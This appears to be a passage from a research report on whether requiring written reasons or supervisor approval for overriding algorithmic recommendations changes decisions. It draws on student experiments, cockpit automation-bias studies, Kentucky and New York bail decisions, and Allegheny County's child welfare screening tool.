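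The companies generally agreed their final forecasts in meetings of marketing, sales, production and forecasting staff, so someone had often already explained the adjustment aloud. The adjusted forecasts were still biased, and planners used information suggesting higher demand much less well than information suggesting lower demand. Discussing a reason in a meeting evidently doesn't guarantee that it is good. *Against your better judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, nevertheless recommends, among other practices, that companies justify adjustments in writing.

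### Reasons for both answers

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a two-sided requirement in a data science course at a US university. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. The researchers then instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to produce eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth proposed an unsuitable structure.

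In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion without giving reasons, and 64 had to write a brief reason for every decision. The requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 percent. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81 percent without the requirement and 86 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 100 students in each group, those percentages would give these totals:

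| Per 100 students | No reasons | A reason for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors, out of 400 flawed suggestions | 260 | 164 |
| Mistaken overrides, out of 400 sound suggestions | 76 | 56 |

In the emissions experiment, by contrast, the burden reduced mistaken overrides but increased missed errors. The threshold model helps to explain why the results differed. If accepting and rejecting both require a reason, the rule adds the same effort to both, so the threshold doesn't change. The students rejected more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, which suggests that they had become better at telling the two apart. A two-sided rule also doesn't make finding errors less worthwhile, because students have to write a reason even when they miss a flaw.

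Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the writing or the additional time helped. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes for those who had to give reasons and two minutes for those who didn't, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per decision. Having to give a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. The researchers point out that suspicion alone should have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions too, but acceptance of those suggestions did not fall.

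A third group of students saw a screen modelled on commercial writing assistants. They could accept all eight suggestions at once, reject them all, or choose to accept only some and then pick them individually. Disagreeing with part of the list therefore took more clicks than accepting everything, and 32 percent of the group accepted everything. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but give no reasons, 31 percent accepted everything, even though doing so saved no clicks. With just over 60 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, but the result is a reason not to blame every careless acceptance on the layout of the screen.

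Sixteen percent of the students who had to give reasons still accepted everything. They often wrote very little, and some repeated the same few words for several suggestions. So a two-sided rule can still leave rejecting as more work than accepting, if a reviewer can get away with "worth adding" when she accepts but feels she needs a proper argument when she rejects.

Students also sometimes rejected a suggestion for the wrong reason. Their most common reason for rejecting the made-up theory was that it contradicted or didn't suit their argument. Only 14 responses mentioned a factual problem. A student who rejects a false theory because it is inconvenient might accept one that supports her argument. Tao and colleagues suspect that asking for reasons mostly helps students who already know enough to spot a flaw, but they couldn't test this because they had no measure of students' prior knowledge.

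Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, far more than students would normally see, and the exercise was ungraded. The 41 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use. The comparison between the groups is more informative because the students who had to give reasons were chosen at random.

Asking for reasons doesn't always improve judgement. In two experiments, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) made people justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. This made people less confident but didn't change how accurate their judgements were or how they reached them. If a reviewer weighing her own view against a recommendation lost confidence in the same way, she might defer to the recommendation more often without learning anything new about the case.

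### Accountability in the cockpit

Researchers were studying ways to make people check automated advice long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in simulated cockpits. They distinguished omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it, from commission errors, where someone follows the aid's instruction despite contrary information or without checking. In this report, commission errors count as missed errors.

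These errors are common even when disagreeing requires no paperwork. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates did simulated flying tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate, so they could have caught each mistake by checking the gauges. On average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

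An office that requires a form to override an algorithm would find some missed errors even if the form had no effect. To estimate how many errors staff missed because of the form, the office would need to know how many they missed without it.

The team tried to reduce these errors by making people feel accountable for their performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. When they reexamined the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, which would explain both their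 sense of accountability and their checking.

Accountability for overall performance is more like a two-sided requirement than an override form, since a pilot who follows a wrong instruction is as accountable as one who ignores a right one. The pilots' results suggest that imposing this accountability may achieve little if people either don't internalize it or already feel accountable. Professionals may well differ from students in this respect, because pilots already have years of training in checking instruments.

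### Comparing one-sided and two-sided rules

None of these experiments compared a one-sided requirement, a two-sided requirement and no requirement on the same task. Comparing the annotators' results with the students' is a poor substitute. The annotators had to find a number in an unfamiliar company's accounts, while the students had to explain what they thought of advice on their own writing. The kind of task and the familiarity of the material could each have affected how carefully people checked, regardless of the requirement.

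Beck and colleagues call for tests with professionals, such as loan officers who must complete extra documentation to reject an AI system's credit recommendation. A hotline could run a similar test by giving experienced supervisors realistic practice referrals, including a few with recommendations that researchers have deliberately made wrong. The researchers would randomly assign each supervisor to write no reasons, reasons for overrides only, or reasons for every decision. If effort affects supervisors as it did the annotators, those who explain only overrides should miss more errors than those who write nothing. If writing reasons helps supervisors as it helped the students, those who explain every decision should miss the fewest.

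The researchers would also need to record how long everyone took. Suppose an office receives 80 recommendations a day, overrides a fifth of them and needs three minutes to write each reason. Requiring reasons only for overrides would take 48 minutes of staff time a day, compared with four hours if acceptances needed reasons too. The test would have to last for weeks, because staff facing that much writing may start pasting the same sentence into every acceptance. Some of the students repeated themselves within eight decisions.

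## Spoken and written reasons in bail decisions

Bail judges make the kind of decision that experiments can only imitate, and court records let researchers study thousands of these decisions. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 added a recommendation to the risk rating its judges already received and told them to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation.

### Kentucky's telephone calls

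After the police in Kentucky bring someone to jail, a pretrial officer who works for the courts interviews the person and fills in a checklist. From March 2011 to June 2013, the checklist had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum score of 24. A pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, scores from 6 to 13 as moderate and scores above 13 as high. Within 24 hours the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line.

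House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's jail and prison population had grown for a decade. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers and judges could previously leave out of the call.

A judge who wanted to set money bail anyway had to give a reason. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court itself considers whether the defendant is a flight risk, is unlikely to appear for trial or is likely to endanger the public. The court "shall order" release without money bail for a low-risk defendant, and the same release is the default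 for a moderate-risk one. A related section, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2013), lets a judge refuse such a release after deciding that the person is a flight risk. A judge who said "flight risk" was therefore naming the legal exception she was using, without having to mention any fact about the defendant.

Kentucky judges must do more than this to refuse release in some other cases. *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* lets defendants earn credit towards their bail for time spent in jail, and requires a judge who refuses release under that rule to give the reasons in a written order. *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* also requires judges to document a refusal to release some people charged with drug offences. Writing an order takes longer than saying two words on the telephone, but comparing refusal rates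 under the different rules wouldn't isolate the effect of the writing, because the rules cover different defendants.

### A recommendation added to a familiar score

Courts often introduce a score and a recommendation together, so a change in judges' decisions could come from either. Albright chose Kentucky because it kept the same scoring formula when it introduced the recommendation. She studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, although her main table of results lists 142,466.

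The bill was about 150 pages long and changed much else. For example, it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so a judge who seemed stricter or more lenient after June 2011 might just have been hearing about different people. Albright therefore left out the offences that the citation rule covered.

She first compared defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, before and after the law. In the low and moderate groups, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about half. The high-risk group had no similar rise.

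Her second comparison was between defendants just above and just below the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first received a recommendation for release. After the law, crossing the cut-off from high to moderate risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because people just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 percent of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail, that is an increase of nearly 40 percent.

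If some judges had never asked about the risk level before June 2011, the law gave them a new prediction as well as a recommendation, so Albright had to adjust the estimate of the recommendation's effect. To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient decisions at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. The ratio of the two suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

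A March 2024 draft gave a different figure, 50 percent, and another 2024 version gave 40 percent. The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025, according to Albright's curriculum vitae. Its weakest point is that she could use less than three months of decisions from before the law, because the scoring formula had changed in March. Her estimates of the old gaps are therefore imprecise.

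A simpler check supports her conclusion. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning they had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell they were low risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66 percent.

### What else arrived with the recommendation

Kentucky judges could already hear the risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed risk should have changed nothing. Albright infers that the recommendation changed judges' incentives. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release, so she takes less of the blame.

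The threshold model gives the same result. Accepting the recommendation means release without money bail, so a missed error is a released defendant who misbehaves. Suppose the judge counts that error as a loss of 40, mostly because of the publicity, and needless money bail as a loss of 10. She sets money bail when the chance of misbehaviour is above 10/50, or 20 percent. If the recommendation halves the first loss, the cut-off rises to 10/30, or 33 percent. She now releases defendants between 20 and 33 percent without money bail, and would do so even if departing from the recommendation took no work.

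This differs from the blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which falls on mistaken overrides. A Kentucky judge had little reason to fear blame for a mistaken override, because the mistake would have stayed hidden. She got relief from blame when she accepted the recommendation and it turned out badly.

But the requirement to give a reason began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants. High-risk cases had no recommendation to depart from, so comparing them with the others doesn't separate the effect of the requirement from that of the recommendation. The 30 to 40 percent is the joint effect of the recommendation, the protection from blame and the reason requirement. Albright doesn't claim to have measured the requirement separately.

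The effort of speaking was probably too small to explain much of the change. If giving the reason takes five seconds, each kind of mistake is worth 100 minutes of work and the judge feels a tenth of the consequences, the requirement raises her threshold from 0.5 to about 0.504. A shift that small could have changed so many decisions only if an extraordinary number of defendants fell between those two values.

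A reason requirement can have an effect without taking long, though. The judge has to think of something to say, which is harder for some defendants than for others. "Flight risk" is an odd description of a person with a settled address who has never missed a court date. If this mattered, the law should have prevented a larger share of overrides among the most harmless defendants. Albright's estimates for individual scores allow a rough calculation:

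| Risk score | Money bail before the law | Fall after the law | Share of money bail decisions that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 14.8 points | 37% |
| 13 | 82% | 10.1 points | 12% |

Difficulty in finding reasons would produce this pattern, but so would protection from blame, because a judge who has less to fear will first release the people who worried her least.

An experiment could separate these explanations. One agency handles pretrial services in all 120 Kentucky counties, so the state could keep the recommendation everywhere and require a reason for departing from it only in counties chosen at random. Any difference in override rates would come from the requirement.

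Albright cites David Hausman's finding that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency's predictions changed at the same time, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from losing the recommendation. The finding also doesn't show how the extra work of overriding a recommendation affects decisions.

### How far judges moved, and for how long

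Despite the 30 to 40 percent increase, most Kentucky judges usually departed from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia, found that the median judge gave release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, an override rate of nearly two thirds. Some judges followed the recommendation more than 70 percent of the time, and others almost never did. All of them could depart from it by saying a few words, so the wording of the requirement can't explain why they differed so much.

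Pretrial release changed even less. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. This is compatible with Albright's larger figure because she counted decisions not to require money, whereas the release rate also includes people who posted bail. Many defendants who avoided money bail because of the law would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

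Stevenson and Doleac report that the release rate rose at first but within a couple of years had fallen below its level before the law. Release without money bail held up somewhat better. The Intercept (2020), describing Stevenson's research, reports an initial rise of 13 points, more than half of which had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

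If effort caused the initial change, we would still need to explain why the change faded, since two words take as long to say in the third year as in the first. Judges may have found one phrase that worked for almost everyone, so they no longer had to think of a reason. They may also have stopped worrying about a law that nobody was enforcing. But Kentucky switched to a different risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in July 2013, which changed how defendants were sorted in later decisions. Albright's data end just before the switch and can't show what happened next.

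Kentucky's Supreme Court has since authorised a protocol that lets pretrial staff release some low- to moderate-risk people charged with certain nonviolent offences without contacting a judge, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page. In those cases the judge has no recommendation to override, so the work of overriding no longer affects the decision.

### Duties to explain in New Jersey and in sentencing

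New Jersey's bail reform law also requires judges to explain departures from the recommendation. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo, 2021) examined how the new procedures worked by observing a random sample of 372 hearings in two of the state's courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of monitoring in 16 percent of cases, or about 60 hearings. Judges granted most of these requests, which led to closer supervision.

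A prosecutor who asks a judge to depart from the algorithm's recommendation has to put together an argument for doing so, and a judge who agrees can adopt it. Even under a strict duty to explain, departing may then add almost no net work for the judge. Refusing the request could take the judge more effort, because it would mean answering the prosecutor in open court. A rule that nominally makes departing more work may therefore make accepting more work in a hearing where one side has asked for a departure.

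Judges skipped procedural steps more often than prosecutors asked to depart from the recommendation. In 39 percent of hearings, Rengifo found at least one sign of a reduced review, such as the judge not openly telling defendants their risk scores and monitoring conditions. Older defendants and most Latino defendants received a more limited review. If judges skip the parts of a hearing that take time, they may also skip explanations, and the legal duty to explain would then be a poor measure of the burden in practice. The study covered courts only after the reform and had no comparison group without a duty to explain, so it can't show whether the duty prevented any departures.

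New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after the reform, but Stevenson and Doleac don't attribute this to risk assessment alone. They point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, while Kentucky's judges must win elections, and that two successive New Jersey governors had championed criminal justice reform.

Sentencing guidelines are an older version of the same arrangement. A table or worksheet turns the offence and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended sentence, and a judge who wants to depart from it typically has to give reasons. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl that used arithmetic mistakes on such worksheets and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed. As in Kentucky, the finding concerns the recommendation and doesn't separate out the effort of explaining a departure.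 Judges also don't always follow a recommendation added to an existing guideline. When Virginia introduced a risk tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from jail or prison, the share of eligible offenders diverted went from 34 to 33 percent.

### Adherence rates from other courts

Several recent studies report how often judges in other places follow risk assessments. Comparing these figures may not reliably show whether paperwork has an effect.

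Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether people will return to court, and it recommended 88 percent of them for release on recognizance, which requires only a promise to come back. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 people in a large county in the southeastern United States. Their results, with Kentucky's for comparison, are:

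| Court and cases | Recommendation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, low and moderate risk (median judge) | Release without money bail | 37% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | 30% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Release on recognizance | 51% |
| New York City, misdemeanours | Release on recognizance | 83% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Anything except release on recognizance | 96% |
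| Southeastern county, all cases | Release | 81% |
| Southeastern county, all cases | Detain | 45% |

Connecting these figures with the burden of overriding would require knowing what each court demands of a judge who departs from the tool's recommendation. This is often unclear because there are few rules on the subject. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk* notes that states have made these tools advisory and that criminal justice lacks the regulations on risk assessment that exist in other areas of law. A judge who ignores an advisory tool may have to give written reasons, brief spoken reasons or none.

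New York City allows a comparison within a single system, because judges in its five boroughs receive the same assessment and work under the same state bail law. In nonviolent felony cases, they followed recommendations for release 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and between 39 and 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, adherence fell from 44 percent in early 2020 to 33 percent by the end of that year, with the pandemic in between. In Queens it fell from 38 to 27 percent between 2021 and 2023. A difference of ten or thirty points between two states could thus have nothing to do with their rules on giving reasons.

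Judges also vary widely in how often they follow the tool. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a RAND report, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where the tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed that recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict adherence, but the factors the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

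Both reports suggest that judges often depart from the tool's recommendation because they weigh the facts differently. In RAND's study, judges weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did. In New York, they were less likely to follow a release recommendation for people with earlier convictions or no current address, although the tool had already taken both into account. They also followed release recommendations less often for Black defendants than for white ones, by 17 points in violent felony cases and by 9 points after Goh and colleagues controlled for other factors. A court's override rate will therefore depend partly on which defendants it sees.

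The override rate depends on where officials set the cut-off for recommending release without money bail. Before Kentucky's law, judges set money bail for 69 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. That would have been the override rate if the recommendation had existed then but influenced nobody. If the state had recommended release only for people with a score of zero, the rate would have been 40 percent, with the same judges making the same decisions. Albright calculates that with a cut-off of 4, instead of 14, the state would have recommended release without money bail for the same share of defendants as were already getting it.

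In the county studied by Bechtel and colleagues, judges followed 53 percent of all recommendations and overrode the rest. Staff recommended detention for 78 percent of defendants, and in nine out of ten overrides the judge released someone whom staff wanted to detain. In New York's violent felony cases, overrides typically went the other way. A single rate combining both directions would make strict and lenient judges look alike. The county's matrix for turning scores into release conditions doesn't contain a recommendation to detain. Pretrial officers added that recommendation, so many of these overrides were disagreements with an officer rather than an algorithm.

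Some apparent overrides may come from judges who never read the recommendation. Goh and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether judges consulted the assessment, and a judge who didn't would still agree with it in some cases and disagree in others. Requiring reasons for departures might lead judges to read the recommendation, since they would need to know what it was before they could explain a departure. Adherence could then rise because judges had read the recommendation, which would be a benefit unrelated to making overrides harder.

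### Scrutiny without paperwork

Public attention can change how often judges follow a recommendation, even when overriding it takes no more work than before. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendation more often brought no clear benefit.

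An approaching election increases the blame a judge is likely to face for releasing someone who then commits a crime, though it adds no paperwork. The blame is especially heavy if the algorithm advised detention. Albright gives the example of a district attorney in Milwaukee whose office had asked for low bail for a man who went on to kill. The district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

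The election study concerns advice to detain, and the same pressure could have the opposite effect on advice to release. A judge who fears headlines about a released defendant has a reason to follow advice to detain and ignore advice to release, unless the recommendation would protect her enough from blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found a similar asymmetry in pretrial hearings, where judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly in response to public scrutiny. A judge who wants to be strict can cite a high score as a reason and leave a low one unmentioned if no rule makes her address it.

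A court testing a reason requirement would have to account for judges' elections. If it introduced the requirement a few months before a contested election, judges might follow detention recommendations more often until the vote and less often afterward. The court could easily mistake the rise for an effect of the requirement and the fall for judges getting used to it. It could avoid this mistake by assigning the requirement to judges at random, with equal numbers facing re-election in each group.

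## Supervisor approval in child welfare hotline screening

Staff need a supervisor's approval and a written explanation to close a referral that Allegheny County's screening tool has flagged as high risk. In the tool's first two years, supervisors closed about four in ten flagged referrals, even though the rule seems to require much more work than the two words a Kentucky judge needed. One likely reason is that the approval rule added little work, because a supervisor was already deciding every referral.

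### How a score sets a default

The tool gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, including siblings who aren't the subject of the report, and staff see only the highest score. If one child scores 12 and another 16, the screener sees a 16, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' FAQs, updated in April 2019. In 2017, about one referral in ten got no score because the county knew nothing about the family beyond details such as age and address.

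Most scores come with a label of low, medium or high and no default. Defaults apply only near the two ends of the scale.

Until November 2018 there was only one such flag, the "mandatory screen-in". The county set its threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. The name was misleading because supervisors could always override the flag, and the county acknowledged this by putting the name in quotation marks. The county made the flag a default rather than a binding rule because it worried about giving the score too much power. When it introduced a new version of the model, it renamed the flag the "high-risk protocol" and added a "low-risk protocol" at the other end.

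| Flag | In use | Applies when | Default | To override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | August 2016 to November 2018 | Score for removal risk reaches the threshold | Screen in | A supervisor, with written justification |
| High-risk protocol | From November 2018 | Score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16 | Screen in | A supervisor, with supporting documentation |
| Low-risk protocol | November 2018 to October 2019 | Score is 10 or less and every child is at least 12 | Screen out | A supervisor |
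| Low-risk protocol, expanded | From October 2019 | Score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7 | Screen out | A supervisor |

The county's April 2024 research summary gives the same thresholds for the high-risk protocol and the expanded low-risk protocol. As of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a score that supports professional judgement but doesn't mention protocols, defaults or overrides. The 2024 rules are therefore the best guide to practice in 2026, though they may no longer apply.

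### Who can change the low-risk default

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that staff can change the low-risk default without a supervisor's approval. The county's documents don't support this. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, a Stanford University evaluation that the county published, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) write that each default holds unless an intake supervisor overrides it. The 2024 summary also gives supervisors discretion to override both defaults.

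A supervisor makes the decision under both defaults, but the paperwork seems to differ. The 2019 FAQs require written justification for closing a high-risk referral but mention no such requirement for investigating a low-risk one. Rittenhouse and colleagues may have had this difference in mind.

### How often supervisors overrode a flag

Published figures suggest that overrides became much less common after 2018, although the earlier and later figures don't measure the same thing.

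| Period | Flag | What the figure counts | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full year of use | Mandatory screen-in | Flagged referrals | 63% | 37% |
| December 1, 2016 to November 29, 2018 | Mandatory screen-in | Flagged referrals | 61% | 39% |
| October 27, 2019 to October 2, 2020 | High-risk protocol | 5,113 child episodes | 82% | 18% |
| October 27, 2019 to October 2, 2020 | Low-risk protocol | 1,741 child episodes | 81% | 19% |

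The first row comes from the county's FAQs, and the second appears both there and in the county's summary of its first impact evaluation. The last two come from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who give more than one end date for their data. October 2, 2020 fits best because it leaves exactly the 180 days of follow-up they needed before their records ended. In its 2024 summary, the county says supervisors override the defaults "regularly" but gives no newer rate.

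That summary also cites a 2018 study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. This is well below the county's own figure of 37 percent for the first full year. The study may have covered different months or counted referrals differently.

In the Stanford evaluation, an "episode" is one referral, or several referrals within 14 days of each other. An episode counts as screened in if staff screened in any of its referrals. A family with three children on one referral counts three times. The figures also include families who already had an open case. From July 2019, the county screened in nearly all new referrals about those families as a matter of policy, so the supervisor had little to decide in those cases.

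The drop remains after a rough correction for open cases, which accounted for 15 percent of all children in the evaluation's discretionary episodes. If the share was the same in the high-risk group and staff screened in all of them, supervisors closed 928 of the remaining 4,341 episodes, an override rate of 21 percent. If the share was 30 percent, the rate would be 26 percent. Both rates are well below 39 percent.

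A stricter approval rule is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the county required a supervisor and a written justification in both periods. Several other things had changed:

- The new model was more accurate. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it didn't, the old model ranked the first as riskier 70 percent of the time and the new one 76 percent.
- The new model took account of the current allegations, which staff had asked for and which the county says gave them more confidence in the score.
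- The high-risk protocol no longer applied when every child was 16 or older.
- The pandemic began halfway through the later period and changed which families people reported.

### The effect of the protocols

Staff would have made many of the decisions the tool recommends even without it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the new model to referrals from 2015 and 2016, before the county had any tool, and found that staff had investigated about half of the children the model would have put in the high-risk group. The baseline for judging a concurrence rate of 61 or 82 percent is therefore about 50 percent.

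Their evaluation then compared similar children in the two periods, adjusting for age, race, past referrals, open cases and the pandemic:

| Group | Screened in before any tool | Screened in with the new tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | 56% | 77% | +21 |
| High score, no protocol | 53% | 52% | −1 |
| Medium score | 45% | 41% | −4 |
| Low score, no protocol | 34% | 29% | −5 |
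| Low-risk protocol | 33% | 26% | −7 |

By far the largest change was in the high-risk group. Children with high scores who weren't subject to the protocol were about as likely to be investigated as before. This suggests that much of the effect came from the protocol, though the protocol combines a notice, a default, a written justification and a later review. Alternatively, supervisors may have taken a score of 19 seriously and ignored a 15. The periods compared were three years apart, and the evaluators warn that they can't separate the tool's effect from that of the policy changes that came with it.

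Only the high-risk protocol seems to require written reasons for an override. In the high-risk group, the share of children whose referrals staff closed fell from 44 to 23 percent, a drop of nearly half. In the low-risk group, the share they investigated fell by a little over a fifth. A larger drop in the high-risk group is what we would expect if having to write reasons discourages overrides. But a supervisor also risks more blame for closing a high-risk referral than for investigating a low-risk family unnecessarily, and that would produce the same pattern even if neither protocol required written reasons.

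The remaining overrides looked safer. Before the tool, courts removed 7.1 percent of the high-risk children within 180 days of staff closing their referral. With the tool, they removed 2.8 percent, or about 26 of 928. The threshold model predicts this kind of improvement when a burden removes the most doubtful overrides, but the improvement doesn't mean that fewer decisions were wrong overall. Removals also fell from 12 to 9 percent among the high-risk children whom the county investigated. Closed referrals looked no safer when measured by new reports, which involved 36 percent of the children within 180 days, compared with 37 percent before.

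### When the approver is already the decision-maker

Allegheny County says that call screening supervisors are the only caseworkers who decide whether to screen a referral in. Under the sign-off rule, a supervisor who decides to close a flagged referral therefore approves their own decision.

The remaining work is the writing and the later review. Suppose the writing takes three minutes, either mistake is worth 100 minutes of work, and she feels a fifth of the consequences. Her threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.575, so she gives up only the overrides she barely favoured. The same rule could be a serious obstacle at a hotline where screeners otherwise decided alone. If a screener needed fifteen minutes to find a supervisor and explain the case, her threshold would be 0.875.

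Other hotlines also involve supervisors from the start. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child protection screening tool, describes an agency where a team of social workers led by at least one supervisor makes each decision. Requiring supervisor approval for overrides would add almost no work there. To make overriding much harder, an agency like that would have to require approval from someone outside the team.

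Allegheny's officials were disappointed with the effect of their defaults. They wrote in 2019 that the defaults had brought "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and that they were considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. The low-risk default had then existed for only a few months.

### Why supervisors disagreed

Making overrides take more work prevents few of them if supervisors are sure that the recommendation is wrong. Supervisors often were sure, and the county's FAQs give one reason. Many of the flagged children were older, and the allegations about them didn't seem like abuse or neglect to the staff. The model rated these children as high risk because of their families' long histories with child protective services and other support services.

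The county answered that these young people really were in danger. Hospital records showed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. But the county also suggested that some of them might be better served by help from outside the child welfare system. A supervisor could therefore agree with the prediction that a teenager was at risk, but override the recommendation because she thought an investigation was the wrong response.

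Investigations often ended without an offer of services. In the tool's first two years, the county offered services to 45 percent of the families it investigated after a mandatory flag, and to 41 percent of those it investigated whose scores were high but not flagged. Supervisors therefore had reasonable grounds to doubt that a visit would lead to any help.

Staff elsewhere have raised similar objections. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing referrals. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and did not account for context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, but Wildeman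 found no evidence that they opposed algorithms on principle. People who already discuss their objections aloud would need little extra effort to write them down.

Allegheny's screeners also had doubts about the tool's accuracy. In a survey about six months after its introduction, half were confident that it could assess risk. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong, and another 11 percent said they often did. Only 11 percent always used the tool when making recommendations.

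Sometimes staff had judged a referral before the tool produced a score. In late 2017, with many calls and several colleagues away, they began sorting referrals into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some referrals in the last pile waited a week or two before anyone ran the tool, which then rated them as high risk. The county found the problem largely by luck, because managers hadn't reported it and nobody was monitoring the timing. A default can't influence a first impression formed a week earlier, though it may still affect whether staff act on it. The county later hired data entry specialists and began tracking how long each referral waited for a score.

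### When the score was wrong

Because of a software fault in the tool's first year, staff saw incorrect scores for some referrals. Field data rarely contain scores known to be wrong, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. According to the county's 2024 summary, their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff's decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had never seen, better than the incorrect ones on their screens.

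They could do this because they had other sources of information. A screener has heard the caller's account and can look up much of the data the tool uses. If the fault hid a family's earlier court cases and lowered its score from 15 to 6, a screener who had already read those cases would be worried regardless of what the tool showed. The paper notes that the county's records contain hundreds of data elements, so nobody could check all of them, but a screener may need only one or two to notice that a score is badly off.

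The staff did take the tool into account. Their decisions matched the two-year risk of removal more closely than in the year before its introduction. They seem to have discounted the score only when it didn't fit the rest of what they knew.

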